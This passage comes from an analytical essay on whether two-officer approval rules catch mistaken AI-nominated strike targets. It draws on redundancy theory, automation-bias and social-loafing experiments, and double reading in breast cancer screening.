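Officers also reject valid targets. Suppose each officer wrongly rejects 5% of the 900 valid nominations, so one officer alone would reject 45. If either of two officers can veto a strike and their wrong rejections are independent, both approve a valid target with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. The pair therefore rejects 9.75% of the valid nominations, or about 88.

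Other rules for settling disagreement give very different results, even with the same officers and independent errors:

| Rule | Wrong targets approved, of 100 | Valid targets refused, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| One officer decides | 40 | 45 |
| Two officers, either can veto | 16 | 88 |
| Two officers, a strike stops only if both refuse | 64 | 2 |
| Two officers, with a third to settle disagreements | 35 | 7 |

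The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, studied this trade-off for organisations that choose among projects. Requiring more agreement stops more bad projects but also rejects more good ones, so the best level of agreement depends on how much harm each error does. Adding people can reduce both errors. The tie-breaking rule in the table does so, but it protects civilians much less than a veto does, and the third officer would have to look at about 134 of the 1,000 nominations.

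Compared with a single officer, two officers who can each veto a strike prevent 24 more wrongful strikes and reject 43 more valid targets, or about 1.8 valid targets for each wrongful strike prevented. That ratio depends heavily on how often the software is wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 nominations were wrong, the second officer would prevent about two wrongful strikes and reject 47 more valid targets, or about 20 for each wrongful strike prevented. A veto is easiest to justify where wrong nominations are common, which is one reason to apply it to old files or untested software before extending it to every strike.

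The two errors also differ in whether anyone can correct them. If an officer refuses a strike on a warehouse, it can go back on the target list the next day with better evidence, but nobody can undo the mistaken bombing of a furniture store. If an officer refuses a strike on a rocket launcher, however, the launcher may fire before anyone reconsiders. The case for letting either officer veto a strike is therefore much stronger in planned bombing than in attacks on launchers that have just appeared.

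### Sagan's warning about redundancy

The discussion so far has assumed that each officer works as carefully with a colleague as alone. The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned such assumptions in his 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan warned that more guards could reduce security through shared causes of failure, shirking and what he called overcompensation.

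A component added as a backup can cause the whole system to fail. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* retells Sagan's example of aircraft engines, in which each additional engine makes a total loss of power less likely but adds another chance of a fire that destroys the plane. Similarly, an extra guard may be working for the attackers. In targeting, a second approver adds one more person who could leak the target list and one more account an enemy could hack.

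Shirking matters more for a two-person rule. Each officer may check less carefully because the other also checks. If this lowers each officer's catch rate from 60% to 45%, and the correlation between their misses (r) is 0.5, about 43 of 100 wrong targets get through, compared with 40 for one careful officer. Two officers do worse than one in this example only because they both shirk and tend to miss the same targets. If their misses were independent, about 30 would get through, even with shirking.

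In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspects that shirking helped cause the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, whose switches were installed upside down even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. The crash is weak evidence of shirking, because 100 diligent people would also miss the error if they all compared the switches with the same wrong drawing. Snook, a US Army officer, studied the accidental shooting down of two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994, which killed 26 people. Snook argues that a radar aircraft's crew failed to intervene partly because responsibility was diffuse.

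Overcompensation means using the added safety to take more risk. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes how NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather partly because the seals in its booster rockets had backups. The first seal's failure led to the failure of the second. A commander with two approvers might accept files with less evidence or ask for more targets a day. Norman adds that dedicated workers get round safety measures that slow the job. Two busy officers might each agree to approve whatever the other had already checked, and their signatures would still comply with the rule.

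### Replies to Sagan

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect one another's performance but questioned how strongly. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard is 75% effective and each new guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six has zero effectiveness. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The force was then far more effective than in Sagan's illustration, and its effectiveness never fell to zero. With a 5% reduction, the force's effectiveness rose to nearly 100%.

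Sagan's own numbers are not evidence against adding a second person either. One guard stops 75% of attacks, while two guards who are each 60% effective stop 84% if they succeed or fail independently. The force stops fewer attacks than a lone guard only when it reaches five guards. Sagan's warning is therefore more relevant to a long chain of sign-offs, in which each person assumes that the others have checked, than to a rule that gives two named people the same question.

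Bunn also gave reasons why more guards might help. Guards who expect to win are more likely to stand and fight, and a larger force can spare enough people for a two-person rule on critical tasks. Similarly, a junior approver with doubts may find it easier to refuse a strike if a colleague has doubts too. But Bunn listed further dangers, including tired staff, hurried background checks and shortened training. A force that doubled its approvers in the first week of a war could face all of these.

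Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. Shared causes of failure made security worse as the guard force grew, while shirking wasted effort and made those shared causes more harmful. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to a shared failure. These results depend on the equations Ghaffarzadegan chose, so they do not show how real guards behave. They do suggest that what approvers have in common deserves more attention than how many there are.

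Dulac and colleagues agree that redundancy guards against random failures and not against errors in the underlying design. But they object that pessimists treat it as the only way to make a system safer, when removing a hazard is often cheaper and more effective. In the example with 25 outdated files, a rule could limit the software to nominating buildings with a recent photograph. If the rule removed all 25, one officer would let 15 wrong targets through, compared with 28 for two officers without the rule. The rule would also hold back some valid targets until someone photographed them again.

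### More strikes and more mistakes

The risk to people who live near possible targets depends on the total number of mistakes, which can rise even when the error rate falls. If software raises the number of nominations from 1,000 to 10,000 and nothing else changes, one officer's misses rise from 40 to 400. Adding a second, independent officer would reduce the 400 to 160, still four times the original number.

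A force can therefore quite easily cancel the benefit of a second check by processing more nominations. If the officers are independent, 2.5 times as many nominations would cancel it entirely. If r is 0.5, an increase of 43% would be enough. Overcompensation could thus defeat a two-person rule even if both officers did their jobs well, because a commander who believed that the second approval made each strike safer might authorise enough extra strikes to kill as many people by mistake as before.

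Adding still more officers would reduce wrongful strikes further, but they would also refuse more valid targets. To keep wrongful strikes at 40 or fewer among 10,000 nominations, the force would need four independent officers, each with a veto, and together they would refuse about 19% of the valid targets. If the file did not reveal the error in a quarter of the wrong nominations, at least 250 of them would be approved however many officers read it.

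The argument from volume concerns the total number of strikes, not their pace. A force that bombs a fixed list of 1,000 targets in one day instead of ten makes the same number of mistakes, unless haste makes its officers less careful. Better software could offset a longer list, but if the list grew tenfold, the share of wrong nominations would have to fall from 10% to 1%. That share could easily rise instead, because planners usually have the best evidence for the targets they already know about and would likely have less evidence for the next 9,000.

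Unless the checks improve, more strikes at the same error rate will produce more mistakes. Anyone who argues that more strikes save lives by shortening a war therefore has to show that they do shorten it.

### The missing numbers

All these results depend on q and r, and nobody can work out their real values from theory. Analysts in the nuclear power industry have faced this problem for decades, because they need to estimate how much more likely an operator is to fail at a task after failing at an earlier one. A handbook published in 1983 gave them equations of the same form as the formula for two officers, with the equivalent of r set at 5% for low dependence, 14.3% for moderate and 50% for high.

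Yang and Park (2026) report in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that these values had no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts kept using them unchanged for more than 40 years. Yang and Park's preliminary estimates, from students operating a simulated reactor, range from about 20% to 100% for different pairs of tasks. The same student performed both tasks in a pair, and each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both tasks failed. The estimates cannot be applied to two officers checking a target, but they suggest that a single value of r would be wrong for many situations.

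Shared errors are easier to measure in medicine, because doctors can often establish the right diagnosis later. But *Complementary Vulnerabilities* reports that no current standard for clinical AI requires researchers to publish how often people and software fail on the same cases. Two equally accurate tools could differ greatly in how many of a doctor's mistakes they would catch, and published results might not show it.

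A military that tested its reviewers on old files with known answers could also measure q and r if two officers judged every file and recorded their verdicts before conferring. If the second officer saw only the targets the first had approved, the military would not learn how often the second would have missed wrong targets that the first caught, so it could not tell how much their misses overlapped. Experiments in which pairs of people check a machine can help show how much less effort each person makes when someone else is also checking.

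Bunn recommended a similar approach for guards, using the mock attacks that nuclear facilities already staged. People from outside the guard force would design the exercises, because guards are unlikely to look hard for evidence of their own shirking. Officers who knew they were being tested would probably check more carefully than usual, so the measured catch rate would be higher than their normal rate.

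## Controlled experiments on people who check machines

Armed forces do not appear to have published how often their approvers catch mistaken targets. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers gave people a task and a machine's advice, made some of the advice wrong, and counted how often people noticed. Unlike investigators after an air strike, the researchers always knew the right answer.

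Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss something the machine did not flag.

### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features, practised on five pictures, and then judged ten more. They had seven or ten seconds to judge each partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, a teammate described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst recommended an answer, and participants could switch to it. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right and whether its source was described as thoroughly tested.

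People changed their answers 23% of the time. After AI advice, the rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25% among those with more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to a little knowledge making people overconfident in AI. But these rates count all switches, including correct ones, and much of the advice was worth following. People had also got only 53% of the practice pictures right on a question with two possible answers, so many of them were close to guessing and had good reason to take advice.

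The general public is a poor stand-in for army officers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right and this error was impossible. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

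This is encouraging evidence about future officers, though it is unclear why the cadets did better. West Point teaches them about AI, and they scored higher than the public on every measure of AI background, but AI background did not predict who made the error in the statistical model. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice pictures right compared with the public's 52%. Skill does not obviously explain the gap, because the model adjusts for practice scores, and people who start with the right answer more often have more chances to be talked out of it. The result rests on 20 errors by cadets, who were all volunteers. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022, three years before the cadets, when people had less experience of AI.

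Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates how much they distrusted the AI. The number of trials used to calculate it is close to the total number of easy trials with AI advice, which suggests that it includes trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If so, someone who answered correctly, saw the AI agree and changed nothing would count as having rejected correct advice.

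### Simulated decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 135 people to act as drone operators and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A humanlike robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

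When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58.3% of the time and reversed the decision to kill or spare implied by their first answer 61.9% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. In a second experiment, with virtual robots that looked more or less human, participants again usually changed their minds when the robot disagreed.

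Participants did not follow the robot blindly, since they were more likely to reverse wrong answers than right ones. If they had reversed 58.3% of their answers regardless of whether those answers were right, accuracy would have fallen to about 46%, lower than it actually was. Those who kept their answers had also been more confident at the start (66 on a 100-point scale) than those who changed them (49).

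Participants who gave way to the robot were not clearly unreasonable. If you think a partner is as accurate as you are and the two of you disagree, each of you is equally likely to be right. But nobody told the participants who had been right, so they could not find out that the robot was guessing. Officers who approve strikes are often in the same position, because they may never learn what was in the building that was hit.

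Holbrook and colleagues also found that participants abandoned a judgment of "enemy" more readily than one of "ally", so a second approver's objection might stop a strike more easily than their encouragement would start one. But the researchers did not intend the experiment as a model of how militaries analyse images. It tested memory for symbols that flashed past, whereas an officer who doubts the software's classification of the warehouse can look at the photograph again.

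### Choosing missiles with a computer's help

When the US Navy was designing a Tomahawk missile that a controller could redirect in flight, Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether software should recommend which missile to redirect. They gave 64 engineering students a printed table of missiles and targets and asked them to choose a missile for a newly appeared target. Each student chose once with the table alone and once with symbols showing the software's ranking of the three possible missiles. For half the students, the software's first choice was wrong because it had not considered a piece of intelligence.

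Students chose faster with the ranking. They usually chose correctly when the ranking was right, but wrong answers became significantly more common when it was wrong. Each student made only one choice with the ranking, on paper, and someone else had already chosen the target, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in an operations room.

In the designers' next prototype, software would find every missile that could reach the target but would not recommend one. Cummings and Guerlain reasoned that a computer is good at checking fuel and warheads but much worse at weighing a late intelligence report. Targeting software could likewise gather everything known about the warehouse without scoring it. A commander with 1,000 nominations a day would probably object, since ranking them is a large part of the software's purpose.

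### One pilot or two

Research on pairs is the most relevant to a two-person rule. It builds on experiments that the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues carried out with NASA in the 1990s. In the first experiment in Skitka's *Automation*, 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

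Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges and map on the same screen contradicted them. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka then tested whether a second person would help. Of the 144 students in this experiment, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs as pilot and co-pilot. The researchers told both members of each pair that they were responsible for watching the gauges and map. The pilot steered and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot also had multiplication problems to do, which stood in for the other work of a real co-pilot.

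Adding a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. The average across everyone in the experiment was 1.85 errors of omission and 3.25 of commission, out of a possible six of each. In the published version, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported that teams and people working alone were equally likely to miss what the aid missed and to follow its wrong instructions.

A person who obeys 3.25 of six wrong instructions fails 54% of the time. If two such people failed independently and either could stop the action, both would fail 29% of the time, or on about 1.8 of the six instructions. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it should have easily detected one that large.

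However, the co-pilots had little power to produce it. They were busy with arithmetic, they looked at the same screen as the pilot, and the pilot could press a button without their agreement. The experiment therefore tests the value of having a colleague nearby who is also supposed to be watching. That is closer to a crowded operations room than to a rule that two officers must each approve the strike. Skitka mentions a parallel NASA simulation in which professional pilots working in pairs also made these errors, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

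### Two people watching the same automation

Skitka's team measured errors but not effort, so they could not tell whether people in pairs had relied on each other to do the watching. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured effort directly in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. Thirty-six people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. One of their three tasks was to watch an automated system that diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber and proposed what to do. They could check each diagnosis by clicking to open two readings. Half believed they were doing this alone. The researchers told the other half that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count.

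People who thought they had a partner checked less, an effect psychologists call social loafing. They fully checked about 85 of the 144 diagnoses, compared with 112 for people working alone. They also checked less as the session went on, while people working alone checked slightly more.

| Who was checking | Diagnoses fully checked, of 144 | Left unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 | 32 |
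| One member of a pair | 85 | 59 |
| Both members of a pair, combined | 125 | 19 |
| Two people who each check as much as a lone worker and choose independently (calculated) | 137 | 7 |

The experiment shows that loafing removed much of the possible benefit of adding a second person. Cymek and colleagues go further and conclude that loafing can cancel the benefit, because the difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant. But the pairs left 40% fewer diagnoses unchecked than people working alone, and an experiment with 36 people could easily fail to confirm a real improvement of that size. The automation never failed, so the researchers could count checks but not caught mistakes.

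Two later experiments by Cymek included automation failures. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the task and expected to be evaluated only as a team made fewer checks, and each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' findings combined, the pairs did no better than one person.

That is worse than loafing by itself would usually produce. If each partner finds 25% fewer failures and their misses are unrelated, a pair loses its advantage only when a person working alone would find at least about 89% of failures. So the people working alone may have been very good, or the partners may have tended to miss the same failures. The gain may also have been too small for the experiments to detect.

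In another group, people working in pairs expected feedback afterwards on their own performance. Each person checked about as much and found about as many failures as someone working alone, and the pairs now did better than single people. This result is the most useful one for drafting a two-person rule, because it suggests that whether a second reviewer adds anything can depend on how a force evaluates its reviewers. A shared signature block would encourage loafing, while separate, named verdicts would make it possible to tell a reviewer who found nothing wrong from one who did not look.

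Feedback is harder to give in targeting, where the truth often stays unknown. But Cymek's participants worked harder even before they received feedback, because they expected it. A force might get some of the same benefit by telling reviewers that auditors will re-examine a random sample of their decisions. The effect would presumably fade if the auditors never reported their results to the reviewers.

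People can also loaf when their partner is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek and other researchers at the Technical University of Berlin had people look for defects on circuit boards. People found fewer defects if they believed a competent robot had already inspected the boards, Gizmodo reported. An officer at the end of the targeting process is in a similar position, since software and several colleagues have already looked at the file.

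### Making people answerable

Despite the feedback result, warning people that they will have to answer for mistakes may not be enough. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried something similar with airline pilots in a flight simulator, imposing accountability had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this is a correlation. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, whatever anyone tells them.

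The two findings are compatible because Cymek's feedback concerned one person's performance on one task. That person could no longer hide poor work behind a partner's, whereas a general warning about responsibility does not prevent this. For the same reason, the clauses in the 2026 bills that make a senior commander answerable for a whole class of strikes may do little to change how a junior officer reads a file.

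Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots explaining their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" cues that had never been there. An officer who writes down the reason for a strike could make the same mistake in good faith, which is another reason to log what the officer opened.

### Training on machine failures

Skitka's experiment with pairs also compared three kinds of training. One group was told that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second group was told that they had to. A third group was also taught about errors of omission and commission, why people make them and how to avoid them.

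The third group obeyed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 in the group told they could check and 3.31 in the group told they must. Flashing the word "Verify" with every instruction made no difference. No form of training reduced errors of omission.

Teaching people about the mistakes they tend to make therefore seems better than ordering them to be careful. Even so, students obeyed more than two in five wrong instructions minutes after someone had explained the problem to them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects both experts and beginners, whether they work alone or in teams. Skitka's result fits that conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate. The West Point results give some reason to hope that years of military education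 do more than a few minutes of instruction, though Kahn and colleagues tested no particular course. These experiments suggest that the operator training in the Senate's draft defense act would help most if it showed officers their own mistakes.

Teaching people about an aid's failures would do little to prevent errors of omission if nothing on the screen prompts them to look for what the aid missed. An officer who understands automation bias still has to think that there might be a clinic next to a warehouse before checking for one.

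### Showing how reliable the advice is

People might trust software more sensibly if they knew how often it was right. Skitka tested a version of this idea by asking 70 students to imagine an aircraft with engine trouble. The flight computer's instruction was to shut down one engine, but the gauges showed that the other was failing. For each choice, the students saw how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

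They showed no overall preference for the computer. When one source was more reliable, most followed it, and when the two were equally reliable, they split about evenly. Skitka concludes that the students in the simulator obeyed wrong instructions because they never looked at the gauges, not because they preferred the computer.

If officers behave the same way, putting the contrary evidence beside the recommendation would help. The screen for the warehouse could show the date of the newest photograph in type as large as the score, so that the officer would not have to search for it. But a hypothetical choice with both reliabilities stated is much easier than a real one, and nobody can give a trustworthy reliability for a type of target on which the software has never been tested.

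The aircraft experiment shows that such labels can mislead. Cadets switched their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to the description, but the adviser described as extensively tested was no more likely to be right, because the researchers had set correctness at random. A confidence score would improve an officer's decisions only if high scores went with fewer mistakes in the conditions where the force used the software.

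### Judging before seeing the advice

Hiding the software's verdict until the officer has reached a view may reduce anchoring, but people who commit to an answer first can still be swayed. In both the aircraft and drone experiments, participants answered before they saw any advice, and Holbrook's participants still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed.

Having people decide before they see the machine's advice may still help. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so neither can show how much worse that group would have done. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, made a more direct comparison, using an AI that advised people on changing the ingredients of a meal. They tested several designs that forced people to think, including one that asked for a decision before showing the advice. Overall, people using these designs accepted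 wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation at once. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so officers might well ask to see the advice immediately.

Asking for a first answer also produces a record. If an officer rejected the warehouse before seeing the score and approved it afterwards, an auditor would know that the score had changed the officer's mind and could ask why.

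### Time pressure

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues report that people use software more when they are hurried. They studied 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had five minutes to match missiles with missions. In one version of the task, new orders reversed the priorities with 90 seconds left, which doubled the odds that participants would use the software for help.

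The plans did not get significantly worse. The software always offered a plan that met the essential requirements, though seldom the best one, so relying on it in a hurry made sense. The best score under pressure came from someone who took the software's plan and then reassigned one pair of missiles. Some others refused to use the software because they thought they could do better by hand. One participant, an experienced US Air Force officer, was used to planning with a computer and accepted its solution as good enough.

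Boussemart and colleagues give no evidence that hurried people accept more mistakes, because the software made no serious ones. Their result suggests a danger only when combined with the others. If a deadline makes officers rely on the software, and people who rely on software miss its failures, an officer with ninety seconds should catch fewer mistaken targets than one with an hour. This inference is reasonable, but none of these experiments tested it by giving people wrong targeting advice and varying only the time they had.

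### When a person and a machine do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, a person working with AI did better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses appeared mainly in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to make the results worse when the AI was better.

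In Skitka's first experiment, students with an automated aid were almost exactly as accurate as the aid alone. They handled 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for students without the aid, but the aid by itself was right on about 88. The students corrected about 5.6 of its 12 mistakes and mishandled about 5 of the 88 events it had got right.

The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled used AI that is now old, and a more accurate system would outperform the human more often. Based on their findings, one might expect human approval of targets to worsen decisions overall as software improves.

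An officer who approves strikes can make the combination of human and software less accurate than the software alone and still prevent wrongful strikes, because approval is a veto. The officer can refuse a target that the software nominated but cannot, at that step, add a wrong one. For example, an officer who refuses 40 valid targets and two mistaken ones lowers accuracy but prevents two wrongful strikes. Accuracy alone cannot determine whether that is a good exchange. The findings of Vaccaro and colleagues apply more directly to officers who choose targets themselves with the software's help, since they can introduce their own mistakes.

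### What the newest experiments add

None of the experiments on aircraft, drones or missiles used advice from a current AI model. In the West Point study, the researchers chose the answer themselves and labeled it as coming from an "algorithm". A current model could write a page of reasons for bombing the warehouse and reply to the officer's objections. That might make a bad recommendation more convincing, or it might give the officer more claims to check and so more chances to find the error. Older experiments with one-line advice cannot show which effect is stronger.

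*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study from November 2025, comes closer to a discussion between an officer and a machine. It compared robot and human advisers on ethical decisions in a military setting. Participants often doubted that the robot had any moral understanding. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody with the robot adviser described following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

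Holbrook's results are a reason to treat such statements cautiously. People can distrust machines in general and still give way when one contradicts them on a question they find hard. The pilots who remembered cues that were never there also show that people's accounts of their own decisions are unreliable. Participants may well have been more sceptical about a moral question than they would be about whether a building holds rockets, because a computer seems more likely to know the answer to the second.

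The cadets' attitudes were consistent with their behaviour. They were more likely than the public to call AI exciting and beneficial, but on balance the cadets disagreed, and the public agreed, that it is more accurate than people. If those attitudes last through an officer's career, the older results from students and the general public may overstate the problem for the US Army. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with mid-career and senior officers and with other services.

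### How far the results carry over to combat

Laboratory experiments are good at comparing arrangements. If pairs loaf when the researchers judge them as a team and stop when they expect individual feedback, the difference is probably real, because the task was otherwise the same. The rates they measure apply much less reliably to other settings. Students on a flight simulator followed 54% of wrong recommendations, but this does not show that officers will follow the same share.

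Combat would make approvers more careful than students in some ways and less careful in others. An officer knows that real people may die, and may have hours rather than seconds to review a planned strike. But the machines in these experiments were wrong often, in 12 of 100 events on Skitka's simulator and in about half of all trials in the aircraft experiment. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research that found people make more errors with automation that is constantly very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. An officer who has approved 500 correct nominations in a row may have stopped checking by the time a wrong one arrives.

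Loafing may also be worse outside the laboratory. Cymek told Robohub that the laboratory setting was the main limitation of the circuit-board study. The researchers noted that loafing is hard to reproduce when participants know they are being watched, and that motivation drops much more on long, routine shifts with little feedback. A targeting cell in the third week of a campaign works under fairly similar conditions, with added pressure from a commander who wants more targets.

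The largest difference is whether the person checking had the information needed to find the right answer. On Skitka's simulator, gauges that never erred were on the same screen as the wrong instruction, and students still followed the instruction more often than not. In the easier rounds of the aircraft experiment, anyone who compared the picture with the guide could find the right answer. The warehouse file, however, may contain no sign that the rockets have gone, so an officer who avoided every error these researchers measured could still approve that strike.

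These experiments also did not test the strongest form of a two-person rule, in which two trained officers study a file separately, work from different evidence, and record their verdicts before either knows what the other thinks. Under such a rule, each officer can refuse.

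## The record of second checks in medicine and nuclear weapons handling

Breast screening comes closer to that kind of rule than the laboratory experiments did. In many European programmes, two trained specialists read every breast X-ray, and in some the second reader cannot see what the first concluded. Doctors later find many of the cancers that both readers missed, so researchers can count failures as well as successes. Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dangerous drug, and the US Air Force requires several teams to check a missile before it leaves the ground.

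### What a second reader of mammograms adds

A reader who sees something suspicious recalls the woman for more tests. Recalling her is like an officer refusing to approve a strike, and missing a cancer is like approving a strike on the wrong target.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 Dutch screenings in which neither radiologist saw the other's verdict and either could recall the woman. The first readers found 616 cancers, and the second readers found another 82, an increase of 13%. The second readers also recalled 530 more women who did not have cancer, about 6.5 for each extra cancer found.

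Over the next two years, doctors diagnosed 162 cancers in women whom the programme had cleared. The first readers had missed 250 cancers, including these and six that a separate review caught. The second readers found about a third of the 250. If they had been as good as the first readers and the two groups' misses had been unrelated, they would have found about 178. The formula for two officers gives a correlation of roughly 0.54 between the two groups' misses, close to the 0.5 in the earlier hypothetical example.

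But part of that correlation comes from cancers that no reader could have seen, such as tumours that had not yet grown. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites retrospective studies in which only 20–30% of cancers that surfaced between screenings had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. If a quarter of the 162 Dutch cases were visible, the second readers found nearly two-thirds of the visible cancers that the first had missed.

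Coolen and colleagues also warn that radiologists might read differently if no colleague were going to check their work. If the first readers were less careful because someone else would look, a radiologist working alone would have found more than 616 cancers, and the benefit of the second reader is smaller than it appears.

English breast screening centres send disagreements between two readers to a third reader or a panel. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) examined a year of results for 805,206 women. In 627 of the 7,055 cancer cases (8.9%), only the second reader spotted the cancer. The first readers alone would have recalled 4.76% of the women, and recalling everyone whom either reader flagged would have raised that to 6.19%. Arbitration reduced the recall rate to 4.08%. The programme found more cancers than the first readers alone while recalling about 5,400 fewer women,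 which supports the theoretical result that a tie-breaker can reduce both kinds of error.

Arbitration can also overrule the person who was right. In the Dutch study *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, the first reader flagged one cancer, but the two readers dismissed it after discussion, and it was found before the next screening.

The extra cancers that second readers find tend to be smaller and less aggressive, and some might never have harmed the patient. These studies count cancers found rather than deaths prevented. A count of strikes that a second officer stopped would have a similar weakness, because some of those strikes might have hit empty buildings.

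Encouragingly, the Dutch first readers found about 71% of the known cancers even though fewer than one woman in 100 had one. People can evidently stay alert for rare problems in routine work, at least if they are specialists who do it constantly. The Dutch radiologists each read at least 10,000 mammograms a year.

### Whether the second reader should see the first verdict

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) covers 1.1 million English women, and some of the second readers could see the first reader's verdict. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that verdict and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader cleared her, the second reader recalled her about 2.3% of the time either way.

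The second result matters more for targeting, where the main worry is that one officer's approval will discourage another from objecting. It suggests this effect may be small, but almost all the cleared women were healthy, so the average could hide a larger effect on the few who had cancer. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch comparison in which programmes found 83% of cancers when second readers were unaware of the first verdict and 76% when they knew it. In the English comparison, the centres that hid the verdict may also have differed in other ways, because even their first readers, who had no earlier verdict to see, recalled fewer women.

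Experience, and perhaps rank, also affects agreement. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) covered 83,265 Scottish examinations in which second readers could choose to look at the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often when the first reader was the more experienced of the two. Pairs that agreed more did not find significantly fewer cancers, but the study left out cancers that surfaced between screenings, so it could not count those that both readers had missed. A junior officer has more reason to defer than a junior radiologist, because the senior officer may also decide the junior's next posting.

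### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace most double reading of mammograms. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, roughly the riskiest tenth. The radiologists saw the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk mammograms. Lång and colleagues explain that second readers in both groups could see the first reader's verdict, so neither group had an independent second reading.

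Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported that screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the group without AI (5.0 per 1,000). With AI, false alarms were not significantly more common, and radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the trial's final results. Cancers that surfaced within two years or before the next screening numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the standard double reading group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial met its goal of showing that AI support was no more than 20% worse. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double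 reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

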